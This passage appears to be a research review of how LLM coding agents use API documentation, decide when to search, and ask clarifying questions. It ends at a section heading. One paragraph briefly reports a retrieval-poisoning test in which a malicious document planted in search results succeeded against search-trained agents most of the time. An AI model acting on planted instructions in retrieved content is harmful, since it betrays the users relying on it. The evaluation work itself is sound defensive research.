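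A changed default can do more harm because the call remains valid but behaves differently. For example, the number of automatic retries in Stripe's library can depend on the version, and a test will catch a change only if it counts the attempts.

Insecure versions are the hardest to notice by running code. Wang and colleagues give the example of `cryptography` 41.0.3, which a model named for a program that needed encryption. It installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities. A lookup would reveal them and often a fix, since Singla and colleagues found that a patched release was already available for 87% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose. But for 37% of those versions, the fix meant moving to a new major version, where developers often change the API. The agent may then have to rewrite its code for a version it remembers less well.

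## What happens when the model is handed the documentation

The simplest way to measure how much documentation helps a model is to put it in the prompt and count how many more programs work. In such experiments, researchers choose which documentation to include, whereas a coding agent usually has to decide whether to search for it.

### Four less common libraries

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used four Python libraries. Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas handle data, and Ivy offers a single interface to several machine-learning libraries. Fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub import each one, compared with more than five million for the popular data library Pandas, so models' training data probably includes little code that uses them.

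The researchers built a task for each of 1,017 functions from an example in its documentation. They removed the line that called the function and asked the model to restore it, given the code before it and the expected output. One task looked like this:

```python
import ivy
x = ivy.array([1, 2, 3])
y = ivy.array([4, 5, 6])
# Missing line, which must produce ivy.array([5, 7, 9])
```

The answer is `ivy.add(x, y)`. A model passed if its code ran and gave the expected output.

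Each model tried the tasks with no documentation, with only the page for the right function, and with five pages chosen by BM25, a search method that ranks pages by the words they share with the task. The table shows the pass rates on Ibis, with the Pandas averages for comparison.

| Library and model | No documentation, % | Five retrieved pages, % | Only the right page, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23.0 | 67.0 | 87.6 |
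| Ibis, GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 | 62.7 | 85.2 |
| Ibis, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.9 | 44.9 | 61.5 |
| Ibis, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.8 | 53.6 | 62.7 |
| Ibis, average | 19.3 | 57.1 | 74.2 |
| Pandas, average | 56.3 | 80.0 | 91.0 |

The other three libraries gave similar results. Average pass rates for all four ranged from 18% to 41% without documentation and from 57% to about 76% with five retrieved pages.

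Documentation seldom made results worse here. Of all the tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 45% only with five pages of documentation and about 4% only without it. When a model failed despite having the right page among the five, it had usually used a function from one of the other pages. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used Polars' `ends_with` where the task needed `starts_with`, but chose correctly when given only the right page.

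These scores are upper limits because the page for the right function included the example that the task came from. The model only had to find the missing line in its prompt.

### Which parts of a page help

Each page had a description, a list of parameters and a code example, and the researchers deleted each part in turn. Deleting the examples lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's pass rates with five retrieved pages from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%. Deleting the descriptions had a much smaller effect, and deleting the parameter lists had almost none.

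Much of the drop in pass rates came from searches missing the right page. Without examples to match against the task, each search method put the right page in its top five results for at most a third of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right page directly, deleting the example lowered the same model's pass rates less, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

The result changed when the example was no longer the answer to the task. Ivy's documentation has several examples for some functions, so for 133 functions the researchers could supply a page whose example differed from the task. That page raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 44% to 79%, but the same page with its example deleted raised it to 83%. Three of the other four models also did better without the example, including the weakest, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which rose from 66% to 78%. The exception was a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons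 at length before it answers.

The models that did worse often copied the example without adapting it. One task called for `ivy.conv1d_transpose` with the padding set to `'SAME'`. The documentation's only example used `'VALID'`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used it too. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the model chose correctly.

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that examples help. Its tasks used functions that library developers had added or changed after 2023, and a model had failed each task three times without documentation. Given only usage examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 67.2% of the tasks. It passed 50.0% with only the function's source code, 43.0% with only its name and parameters, and 3.2% with only an explanation of how it works. With all four, it passed 71.4%. The ranking held when the researchers used new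 examples that had played no part in building the tasks.

Adding names and parameters to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% on functions that had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% on entirely new ones. An example shows one valid call and can easily leave out the parameter that changed.

### Errors on the page, and in memory

Chen and colleagues also planted errors in the documentation. In one test they put a false prefix on function names in the example code, so that `ivy.add` became `ivy.func_add`. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate on the less common libraries fell by 37%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's fell by only 5%. Putting the same error in the description and parameter list lowered both models' pass rates by about 3%. Adding an invented parameter also did little harm, because the example showed that the call worked without it.

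On Pandas, the false prefix in the examples barely affected GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They knew the library well enough to ignore it.

This reliance on memory is also a problem when the documentation is right and the model's memory is out of date. Ashik and colleagues gave 11 older models information about 270 real changes to Python libraries. With only a short note about each change, the models used the new function, at least in part, about 75% of the time. Of the programs that used it, 43% ran, compared with 66% when the models had full documentation. When models ignored a change, they often left the function out or kept using the old one. Asking them to reason first or check their code afterwards raised the share of programs that ran by about 11%.

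Larger models may not be better at following the documentation they are given. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that when the prompt contradicts what a model has learned, the model relies more on its own knowledge if it is larger or the task is easier.

### When the search returns the wrong page

An earlier study, *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), found that documentation could do serious harm. It introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 tasks that each need one call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The study grouped the functions being called by how often each appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Rare functions appear at most 10 times and common ones more than 100 times.

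The table shows how often GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, wrote a valid call. "Selective" refers to DAG++, a method that looks up documentation only in case of doubt.

| Functions | No documentation, % valid | Always supplied, % valid | Selective, % valid | How often the selective method looked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 93.7 | 54.6 | 94.2 | 3.4 |
| Medium | 78.7 | 53.3 | 82.0 | 9.3 |
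| Rare | 38.6 | 47.9 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| All | 66.4 | 51.5 | 74.6 | |

Always supplying documentation improved performance on rare functions but lowered it by 39 points on common ones. The researchers had set their search to return the right page only half the time, so the drop shows how much irrelevant pages can hurt a model that already knew the answer. In a test with a small model, StarCoder2-3B, the search had to be right more than 80% of the time before documentation stopped hurting performance on common functions.

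This probably explains why documentation helped even with Pandas in the 2025 study. BM25 usually retrieved the page containing the answer, and the model received five pages instead of one.

But finding the right page is not always enough. When Liu and colleagues replaced the hand-picked documentation with five search results, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. On tasks where the search found the right function, the rate was still 6.4 percentage points lower than with that function's full documentation alone. The other results may have distracted the model, or the search may have returned only part of what the model needed.

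In contrast to the 2025 study, Jain and colleagues found that a list of arguments was the most useful part of a page. When the right page was always supplied, the function's name and arguments raised StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls from 41.8% to 86.8%, while a description alone raised it to 53.2%. The difference is largely due to the scoring. CloudAPIBench counts a call as valid if its arguments fit the function's definition, which is what the list describes. The researchers did not run the calls to check whether they completed the task.

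### Looking up only doubtful names

DAG++ lets the model write a first draft of the call from recall and then applies two tests:

1. Is the function's name in an index of all the functions that the cloud services offer? If not, look up documentation.
2. How confident was the model in the name? The method takes the probability that the model gave to each token of the name and uses the lowest. If that is below 0.8, look up documentation.

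If the draft passes both tests, the program keeps it. Otherwise the program searches for documentation that matches the draft, puts that documentation at the top of the prompt and has the model write the call again.

One of the tasks concerns Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The program has already opened a storage container as `client`, and a comment asks it to mark blobs (stored files) or snapshots for deletion. The right call is `client.delete_blobs`. Here are four drafts a model might write, with made-up probabilities:

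| Draft | In the index? | Token probabilities | Lowest | What DAG++ does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `remove_blobs` | No | | | Looks it up |
| `delete_blob` | Yes | 0.98, 0.64 | 0.64 | Looks it up |
| `delete_blobs` | Yes | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91 | 0.91 | Keeps it, correctly |
| `delete_blob` | Yes | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.90 | Keeps it, wrongly |

The second draft shows why the method uses the lowest probability instead of the average. `delete_blob` is a real function that deletes a single blob, so it passes the index check. Its two probabilities average 0.81, just above the threshold, but the lower one shows that the model was unsure how the name ended. If the search then finds the right page, the model sees that `delete_blobs` has one required argument, `blobs`, and several optional ones such as `delete_snapshots`.

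In the last draft, the model is confident but wrong about a function that exists, and neither test can catch the mistake. Such mistakes were fairly common. Without documentation, 61.4% of GPT-4o's calls to rare functions were invalid, but DAG++ looked up documentation for only 50.6% of these functions, so an invalid call went unchecked for at least 10.8% of them.

The index test alone did about as well overall as always supplying documentation to StarCoder2-3B, and it avoided the damage on common functions. It is also easier to use because it doesn't need the model's token probabilities. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existence test to decide how to search, rather than whether to search. The system asks the model which functions a deep-learning program will need, then checks each name against the installed library. If the name exists, the system searches for its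 documentation by name. If it doesn't, as with the invented `torch.nn.Concatenate`, the system searches by meaning, since the name still gives a clue to the function needed.

### The project's own code as the source

Many of the functions an agent calls are defined in the project itself and have no public documentation. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 200 pieces of code from a Huawei project. The models hallucinated 12.75% of the calls to outside libraries but 85.25% of the calls to the project's own functions. When the prompt listed the valid functions, the models still got 44% of the calls to the project's own functions wrong.

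The group's system, MARIN, also prevents the model from writing an invalid name. In one Java project, a program needs to know whether a simulated character will react to something. The right method is `willReact()`. A model that had been shown similar code from the project wrote `getReact()`, which follows Java's naming habits but doesn't exist. MARIN handles such a call in three steps:

1. It analyzes the project without running it, lists the methods that the program can call at that point, and puts the list in the prompt with an outline of the related files.
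2. It splits each valid name into tokens and arranges them in a tree. `willReact` becomes `will`, `Re`, `act`.
3. As the model writes the call, MARIN blocks every token that does not continue a valid name. It also blocks arguments if the method takes none.

The researchers tested it on APIHulBench, a benchmark of 416 calls from 98 recent Java projects. These are the results for the 221 calls that come early in a function, where the model has the least code to go on:

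| Model | Exact call, function only, % | Exact call, similar code added, % | Exact call, MARIN, % | Hallucinated, similar code added, % | Hallucinated, MARIN, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 15.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 19.5 | 31.7 | 81.9 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 35.7 | 46.2 | 81.9 | 47.1 | 11.8 |

The benchmark still reports hallucinations for a model restricted to valid names, probably because of how it counts them. For every model, the hallucination rate and the share of calls with the right name add up to slightly more than 100%, so the rate apparently includes calls to a real method other than the one the programmer used. MARIN can rule out invalid names such as `getReact`, but it cannot determine which valid method the program needs.

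Blocking tokens accounted for only about 9 points of the exact matches on these calls. Most of the gain came from the information about the project. That suits coding agents, which can open the file that defines a class and read its method names, even though a harness usually can't control how a commercial model picks its tokens.

### Newer models that can read the code

Most of the models in these experiments are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 study on the leading models of 2026. *NovelAPIBench* comes closest, but it also used small open models of at most 32 billion parameters.

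Newer models still seem to benefit from documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) includes 100 questions about well-known Python projects whose answers appear only in the documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 without access to the project, 0.87 with the code, and 0.95 with both the code and the documentation. Across the four models tested, documentation added an average of 0.07, about a third of what the code had added. These results are for answering questions and may not apply to writing working programs.

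Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested programming more directly, using written descriptions of a project's own files. When they withheld the source file from the agent, a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 0.08 to 0.71. When the agent could read the file, the description made no difference across two model families and ten projects.

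The exception was information that the code did not contain. In one small test project, a program checks access rules in the order it receives them. Only the description stated the intended policy, which was to apply rules by priority and let a denial override a permission of equal priority. A weak model asked to add a method that followed the policy failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. Two other projects of this kind gave the same result.

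Agents do not always make good use of the documentation they are given. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, told agents to read a library's documentation and write as little code as possible. The agents still rewrote features the library already had. This duplication was hard to see in the test results, because the agents passed about as often with no library at all, but their programs were much longer than an expert's.

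Finally, apart from the errors that researchers planted, these experiments mostly used documentation that matched the library, but many official pages are obsolete or incomplete, as Kou and Chen (2026) note in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*. Unlike a coding agent with the library installed, the models in the 2024 and 2025 experiments could not check a page against the library before answering.

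## Agents that must decide for themselves whether to look something up

The clearest experiments on when to look something up use trivia instead of code. A trivia question has a fixed answer, so researchers can check whether the model could have answered it without searching.

Search-R1, a training method from 2025, gives a language model a search engine and rewards it for each correct final answer, regardless of how often it searches. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained this way on seven sets of questions. The model searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory.

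### Scoring the decision to search

To score such decisions, Lin and colleagues first find out which questions the model can answer without search. On those questions, the right decision is not to search. They then calculate an F1 score from two numbers:

- Decision precision is the share of the questions on which the model skipped the search that it could in fact answer from memory.
- Decision recall is the share of the questions it could answer from memory on which it skipped the search.

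Search-R1 never skipped a search, so its decision recall and F1 score were both zero. These scores understate how well it did, because searching was the right decision on 72.4% of questions. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right decisions on known questions and on unknown ones, was 50%, the same as deciding at random.

The researchers also trained a model with no access to search. It answered 27.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.4% for Search-R1, but got a higher decision score. Its decision recall was 100% and its decision precision 27.6%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.276 × 1 / 1.276, or about 43%. The paper lists the F1 as 27.6%, which is the model's accuracy. The higher score doesn't show better judgment, because a model that never searches has a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than chance.

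### Rewarding the decision separately

Penalizing every search is an obvious way to discourage unnecessary ones, but it can teach a model to search less without teaching it when to search. In one of the comparison methods, a correct answer scored 1 point minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer scored 0. The penalty was the same whether or not the model needed the search.

AdaSearch trains the decision and the answer separately:

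1. The model practices answering each question in two ways, once from memory alone and once with search. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.
2. The trained model answers each question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the researchers label the question as known. The model then learns to reason about whether it can answer by itself and to conclude "yes" or "no". It earns 1 point if its conclusion matches the label.

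When the finished system gets a question, the model first decides whether to look something up. The program around it then prompts it either to answer from memory or to search.

The table shows averages over the seven sets of questions for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Training method | Correct answers, % | Decision precision, % | Decision recall, % | Decision F1, % | Balanced accuracy, % |
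|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Fixed charge per search | 33.2 | 36.1 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 69.7 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 54.0 | 76.3 |

AdaSearch searched about a third less often than Search-R1, and its accuracy was about two points lower. It was still poor at judging when to rely on memory, since more than half of the answers it gave without searching were wrong. Searching would not have fixed all of those answers, because even Search-R1 got most questions wrong.

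Searching less also reduced exposure to bad sources. In a separate test, the researchers planted a malicious document in the first search results. The attack succeeded against Search-R1 in 91.7% of cases and against AdaSearch in 76.7%, mainly because AdaSearch searched less often.

The model with the best decision score was not the most accurate. When Lin and colleagues labeled a question as known only if 90% of the memory answers were right, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, but average searches per question rose from 1.08 to 1.21 and decision F1 fell to 46.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the resources a search takes and the harm a wrong answer does, neither of which F1 measures.

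### Labeling what a model already knows

A label marking whether the model needs to search for an answer can go out of date during training. In an experiment in *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300. A fixed penalty per search worked badly in this experiment too, and training collapsed around step 250.

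SAAS therefore keeps updating the labels. The current model answers each question several times with search and several times without. If enough of the answers without search are right, the question counts as known, and SAAS penalizes every search. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that a correct attempt needed. In unclear cases it doesn't penalize searching. The penalties begin only once accuracy has stopped improving and apply only to fully correct answers, so that the model learns to search effectively before it learns to search less.

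Using the same small model, SAAS answered 45.8% of questions correctly with an average of 1.13 searches per question, while Search-R1 answered 41.2% correctly with 1.47 searches. With a larger model, the rival method HiPRAG was slightly more accurate than SAAS (49.8% to 48.7%) but searched more than twice as often. These figures are not comparable with those in AdaSearch, which measures accuracy differently.

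*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a more lenient method, AKBE, which treats a question as known if even one answer from memory is right. On one model, AKBE raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points and cut tool calls by 18%.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times from memory and is right twice. AdaSearch would label the question as unknown, and AKBE would label it as known, although the two correct answers may have been lucky guesses. With a threshold of five, SAAS would leave the question undetermined and not penalize searches.

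These labels don't cover questions that neither the model nor the search engine can answer. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) also scores the quality of the search results, and trains the model to decline to answer when both its memory and the results are unreliable. A coding agent in that position could ask the user.

### From trivia to code

These methods are promising for coding agents, but code differs from trivia in several ways.

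AdaSearch used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the right answers did not change between training and testing. In code, the right answer can depend on the library version, so a label that was right during training can be wrong for the user's project.

Unlike a model answering trivia questions, a coding agent can also catch some mistakes by running the program. Looking things up therefore matters most when a mistake would not cause a visible failure.

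A trivia question requires one or a few decisions about whether to look something up, whereas a program may contain dozens of library calls, each requiring its own decision. If an agent writes 20 calls from memory and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67%. Each decision is also harder to reward, because a failed test doesn't show which lookup the agent should have made.

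A model may correctly judge whether it needs a tool and still not act on that judgment. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, asked them which tools each task required, and separately observed which tools they used. On tasks that needed no tools, such as translation, GPT-5.5 said so 68% of the time but worked without tools only 33% of the time. On mixed tasks, in which only some steps need a tool, it named exactly the right tools 71% of the time but used exactly those tools 15% of the time.

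These were not coding tasks, and the researchers relied on language models to decide which tools were necessary. But the gap suggests that teaching a model to identify which questions it can answer from recall isn't enough. AdaSearch partly avoids the problem because the program around the model carries out the decision. A coding harness could do the same, for example by opening the documentation whenever the model reports low confidence about a function.

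### How often coding agents open documentation

There is little evidence on when coding agents look things up. Nobody appears to have calculated a score like AdaSearch's for library calls, which would require testing whether the agent can write each call correctly from memory. The closest result comes from Spira and colleagues, whose agent almost always got GitHub addresses wrong when it skipped the search.

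In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined records of 557 real coding sessions contributed by developers. Only 3.2% of the recorded actions involved documentation. Of those, 60.5% involved instruction files for agents or notes agents had written for themselves, and 1.3% involved API references.

Agents rarely turned to documentation after a failure, such as a failed test or a tool error. Across 2,034 failures, the agent's first response was to read code in 31.0% of cases, retry the same action in 19.9%, read documentation in 5.4%, and ask the user in 0.4%. Many of these failures may not have called for documentation.

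The records also miss some lookups because they show only files in the project. They leave out web pages and instruction files that the harness loads at the start of a session. Gao and Chen found no case of an agent explicitly checking its code against the documentation, although an agent could do that in its reasoning without leaving a trace.

### A vendor's test: instruction file or skill

If agents often fail to look things up, developers can try to prompt them by putting information in a project instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads in every session. They can also offer the information as a skill, which takes effect only if the agent opens it.

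The best-known comparison is Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from early 2026. Vercel tested agents on Next.js, the website framework it develops. The tasks focused on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and missing from the models' training data.

| What the agent had | Overall pass rate, % | Passed the tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53 | 63 |
| Documentation as a skill | 53 | 58 |
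| The skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79 | 84 |
| An index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100 | 100 |

In 56% of cases the agent never opened the skill. When explicitly instructed to open it, the agent did so more than 95% of the time, but the results depended on how the instruction was worded. When agents were told that they must use the skill, they sometimes followed the documentation and overlooked the project. In one task, an agent given this instruction wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the configuration file. When agents were told to explore the project first, they made both changes.

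The instruction file contained only an index of about 8 kilobytes, so the agent still had to open the pages it needed. Vercel's explanation that the file worked better because it leaves the agent no decision to make is therefore not quite right. The file also included an instruction to prefer retrieved information to what the agent had learned in training. So the test compares two ways of prompting an agent to look something up, and Vercel did not test the index without that instruction.

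The test was also small. Vercel does not give the number of tasks, but all the pass rates are consistent with 19 tasks. If that is the number, the apparent harm from the unused skill (58% against 63%) is a difference of one task. Vercel also does not name the agent or the model.

Other skills trigger more reliably. In an experiment in *Skill Roulette* (2026), the descriptions of only 64 of 600 skills (11%) failed to make the agent open them.

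Vercel has built its finding into Next.js. Since version 16.2, the Next.js setup program has given new projects an `AGENTS.md` file that points agents to documentation for the installed version. According to the Next.js guide for agents, the file includes a warning that "APIs, conventions, and file structure may all differ from your training data" and an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing any code. In version 16.3, Next.js dropped the tools that let agents query its knowledge base on demand.

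### Independent tests of instruction files

Independent studies have found much smaller effects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. It used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files.

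Files that the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents followed the files' instructions, which led them to explore and test more and so raised the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that agents cannot find in the project's ordinary documentation, such as an unusual convention.

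*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared an instruction file with on-demand documentation more directly. The tasks were real changes to three Python projects. Agents worked with no extra information, with the whole `AGENTS.md` file in the prompt, or with a wiki they could open when they wanted.

| Agent | No extra information, % passed | `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, % passed | Wiki on demand, % passed |
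|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But with 17 tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. In two of the three projects, the wiki was 10 to 18 times as long as the instruction file, so the comparison varied the content as well as how the agent got it.

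Khatri inspected the attempts that nearly passed and found that they failed because of mistakes in design and execution, not because the agent lacked facts about the project. That helps explain why Vercel's result was different. Vercel chose functions that the models could not have learned, while the independent studies mostly used ordinary changes to projects whose code the agents could read. An instruction file can't add much if the agent already knows its contents or would find them anyway. Arman and Molybog found the same for descriptions of source files.

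In one of Khatri's projects, `AGENTS.md` included a useful warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 23% faster. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, but the warning is a plausible explanation because an agent could otherwise learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

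### What agents read in a repository

Agents look things up far more often in a project's own code than in documentation. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures how well they choose what to read, using 1,136 tasks from 66 projects. For each task, experienced developers started from a working fix and marked the lines of code someone would need to see to write it. The benchmark compares those lines with the ones the agent gathered. The table shows results on 500 of the tasks for four models from 2025, all run with the same simple agent.

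| Model | Needed lines that it gathered, % | Gathered lines that it needed, % | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 |

The paper concludes that all the models tend to gather too much information rather than miss something. Its figures support that for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the other two models gathered less, missed more and solved fewer tasks. This suggests that reading too little did more harm than reading too much, although four models are too few to be sure.

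A model answering trivia questions can first assess whether it can answer without searching, but a coding agent often has to open a file to find out whether it is relevant, so reading unneeded lines is not necessarily a sign of poor judgment. More elaborate search tools did not solve this problem. With GPT-5, agents that used them solved 45.2% to 51.2% of the tasks, compared with 47.2% for the simple agent, which searched with ordinary shell commands.

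Agents also didn't always use the right code after finding it. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential, and the lists often left out needed code that the agent had already read. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out the most. When they failed for that reason, another search would not have helped, because they had already opened the right file.

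## Incomplete bug reports: Ambig-SWE and CLARITI

Some facts missing from a bug report are in neither the code nor the documentation. If the report says only that a function fails on some inputs, the agent can't look up which input the reporter tried or what they expected to happen. It may find out by experiment, but otherwise it has to guess or ask.

Bug reports are convenient for testing this because researchers can remove details from a complete report and then run the project's own tests on the agent's fix. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026) did this with the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had already judged these issues complete enough to solve. GPT-4o then shortened each one so that it conveyed the general problem but, in theory, not enough detail to fix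 it.

The researchers compared three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue and the developers' comments on it, but cannot ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the short version and cannot ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent gets the short version and can question a simulated user up to three times.

GPT-4o also played the simulated user. It had the original issue, the developers' comments and a list of the files that needed changing. If that material didn't contain the answer to a question, GPT-4o had to reply that it didn't have the information.

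This design separates three skills: noticing that something is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. The six models ran in OpenHands and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now out of date.

### Noticing that something is missing

When the instructions did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. To test whether the models could notice missing information, the researchers gave them a random mix of original and shortened issues and recorded whether they asked anything in the first three turns. A model that always or never asked would be right about half the time.

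Ambig-SWE tested three instructions. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully for missing details first, and the strong one told it that its success depended on having every relevant detail.

| Model | Neutral, % right | Moderate, % right | Strong, % right | Gaps missed, neutral, % | Gaps missed, strong, % | Asked without need, strong, % |
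|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 74 | 89 | 44 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 84 | 76 | 81 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 | 57 | 63 | 97 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 57 | 51 | 31 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 47 | 52 | 57 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result, 89%, but only with the strong instruction. With the neutral instruction, it missed 44% of the gaps. Stronger wording made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the two best models in the group at programming.

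The gaps in the shortened issues should have been easy to notice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally incomplete issues more often kept concrete details such as code snippets and error messages. An agent may find it harder to notice one missing detail in an otherwise full report.

Newer agents still often fail to ask necessary questions when a prompt leaves the decision to the model, according to *CONTRA* (2026). The harness also affects how often agents ask for clarification. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the share of tasks on which they asked varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points).

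One remedy is to have a separate agent find the gaps. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of the same benchmark. The system with a separate agent solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

### What the answers were worth

To measure how well models used answers, the researchers wrote a prompt that said the user had hidden details and required the agent to ask for them before doing anything else. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped this step anyway, so they added a stage in which it could only ask questions.

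All six models solved significantly more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden one, but significantly fewer than with the full issue. The largest relative improvement over Hidden was 74%, equivalent to a rise from 23% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full success rate, the two older Claude models about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%.

These gains apply to agents that don't have to decide whether to ask. An agent that decides for itself would gain less, since even Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about only 56% of the shortened issues under the neutral instruction.

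Sometimes a model filled the gap from memory instead. One issue concerned how a program reads two-digit years, and the short version left out the rule the program should follow. Qwen 3 Coder used internet standards it recalled to infer that the program's fixed cutoff was wrong, and its fix passed. That could be good judgment, but the issues are public, so the model may also have seen the real fix in training. Either would raise scores in the Hidden setting and make asking questions look less valuable than it is for a private project.

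Models that were better at coding did not always make better use of the answers. After asking, Claude Haiku 3.5 solved fewer issues than Claude Sonnet 3.5 (26.8% against 39.6%), but each recovered about the same share of its own Full score. King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, likewise found that better coding models are not always better at dialogue with a user.

### Expected behavior and file locations

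An agent can ask the user what the program should do, which perhaps only the user knows. It can also ask which file to change, though it could find that by searching the project.

For example, one shortened issue reported that a class called `InheritDocstrings` mishandled properties. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked what the incorrect behavior was, which the code alone might not reveal. It also asked where the class was, and the simulated user replied with `astropy/utils/misc.py`, a file the model could have found quickly by searching for the class name.

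Nearly every conversation covered the program's behavior, while requests for file locations were less common. The table compares success with and without them.

| Model | Issues where it got file locations, % | Solved without them, % | Solved with them, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6 | 55.4 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0 | 37.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 36.9 |
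| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

Getting file locations nearly tripled DeepSeek-V2's success rate but made little difference to the two strongest models, which could find the files themselves. Qwen 3 Coder often searched for a file after the user had told it where to look. The models chose when to ask, so the issues in the last two columns may differ in difficulty. The paper's text gives much lower overall success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder (41.8% and 46%) than this table implies, so the absolute success rates in their rows are uncertain.

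The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they could not find. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked right away, and some of their questions were about details they could have read in the code. Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0, but both got about the same amount of new information from the answers, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of what the agent knew.

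### Estimating which details matter

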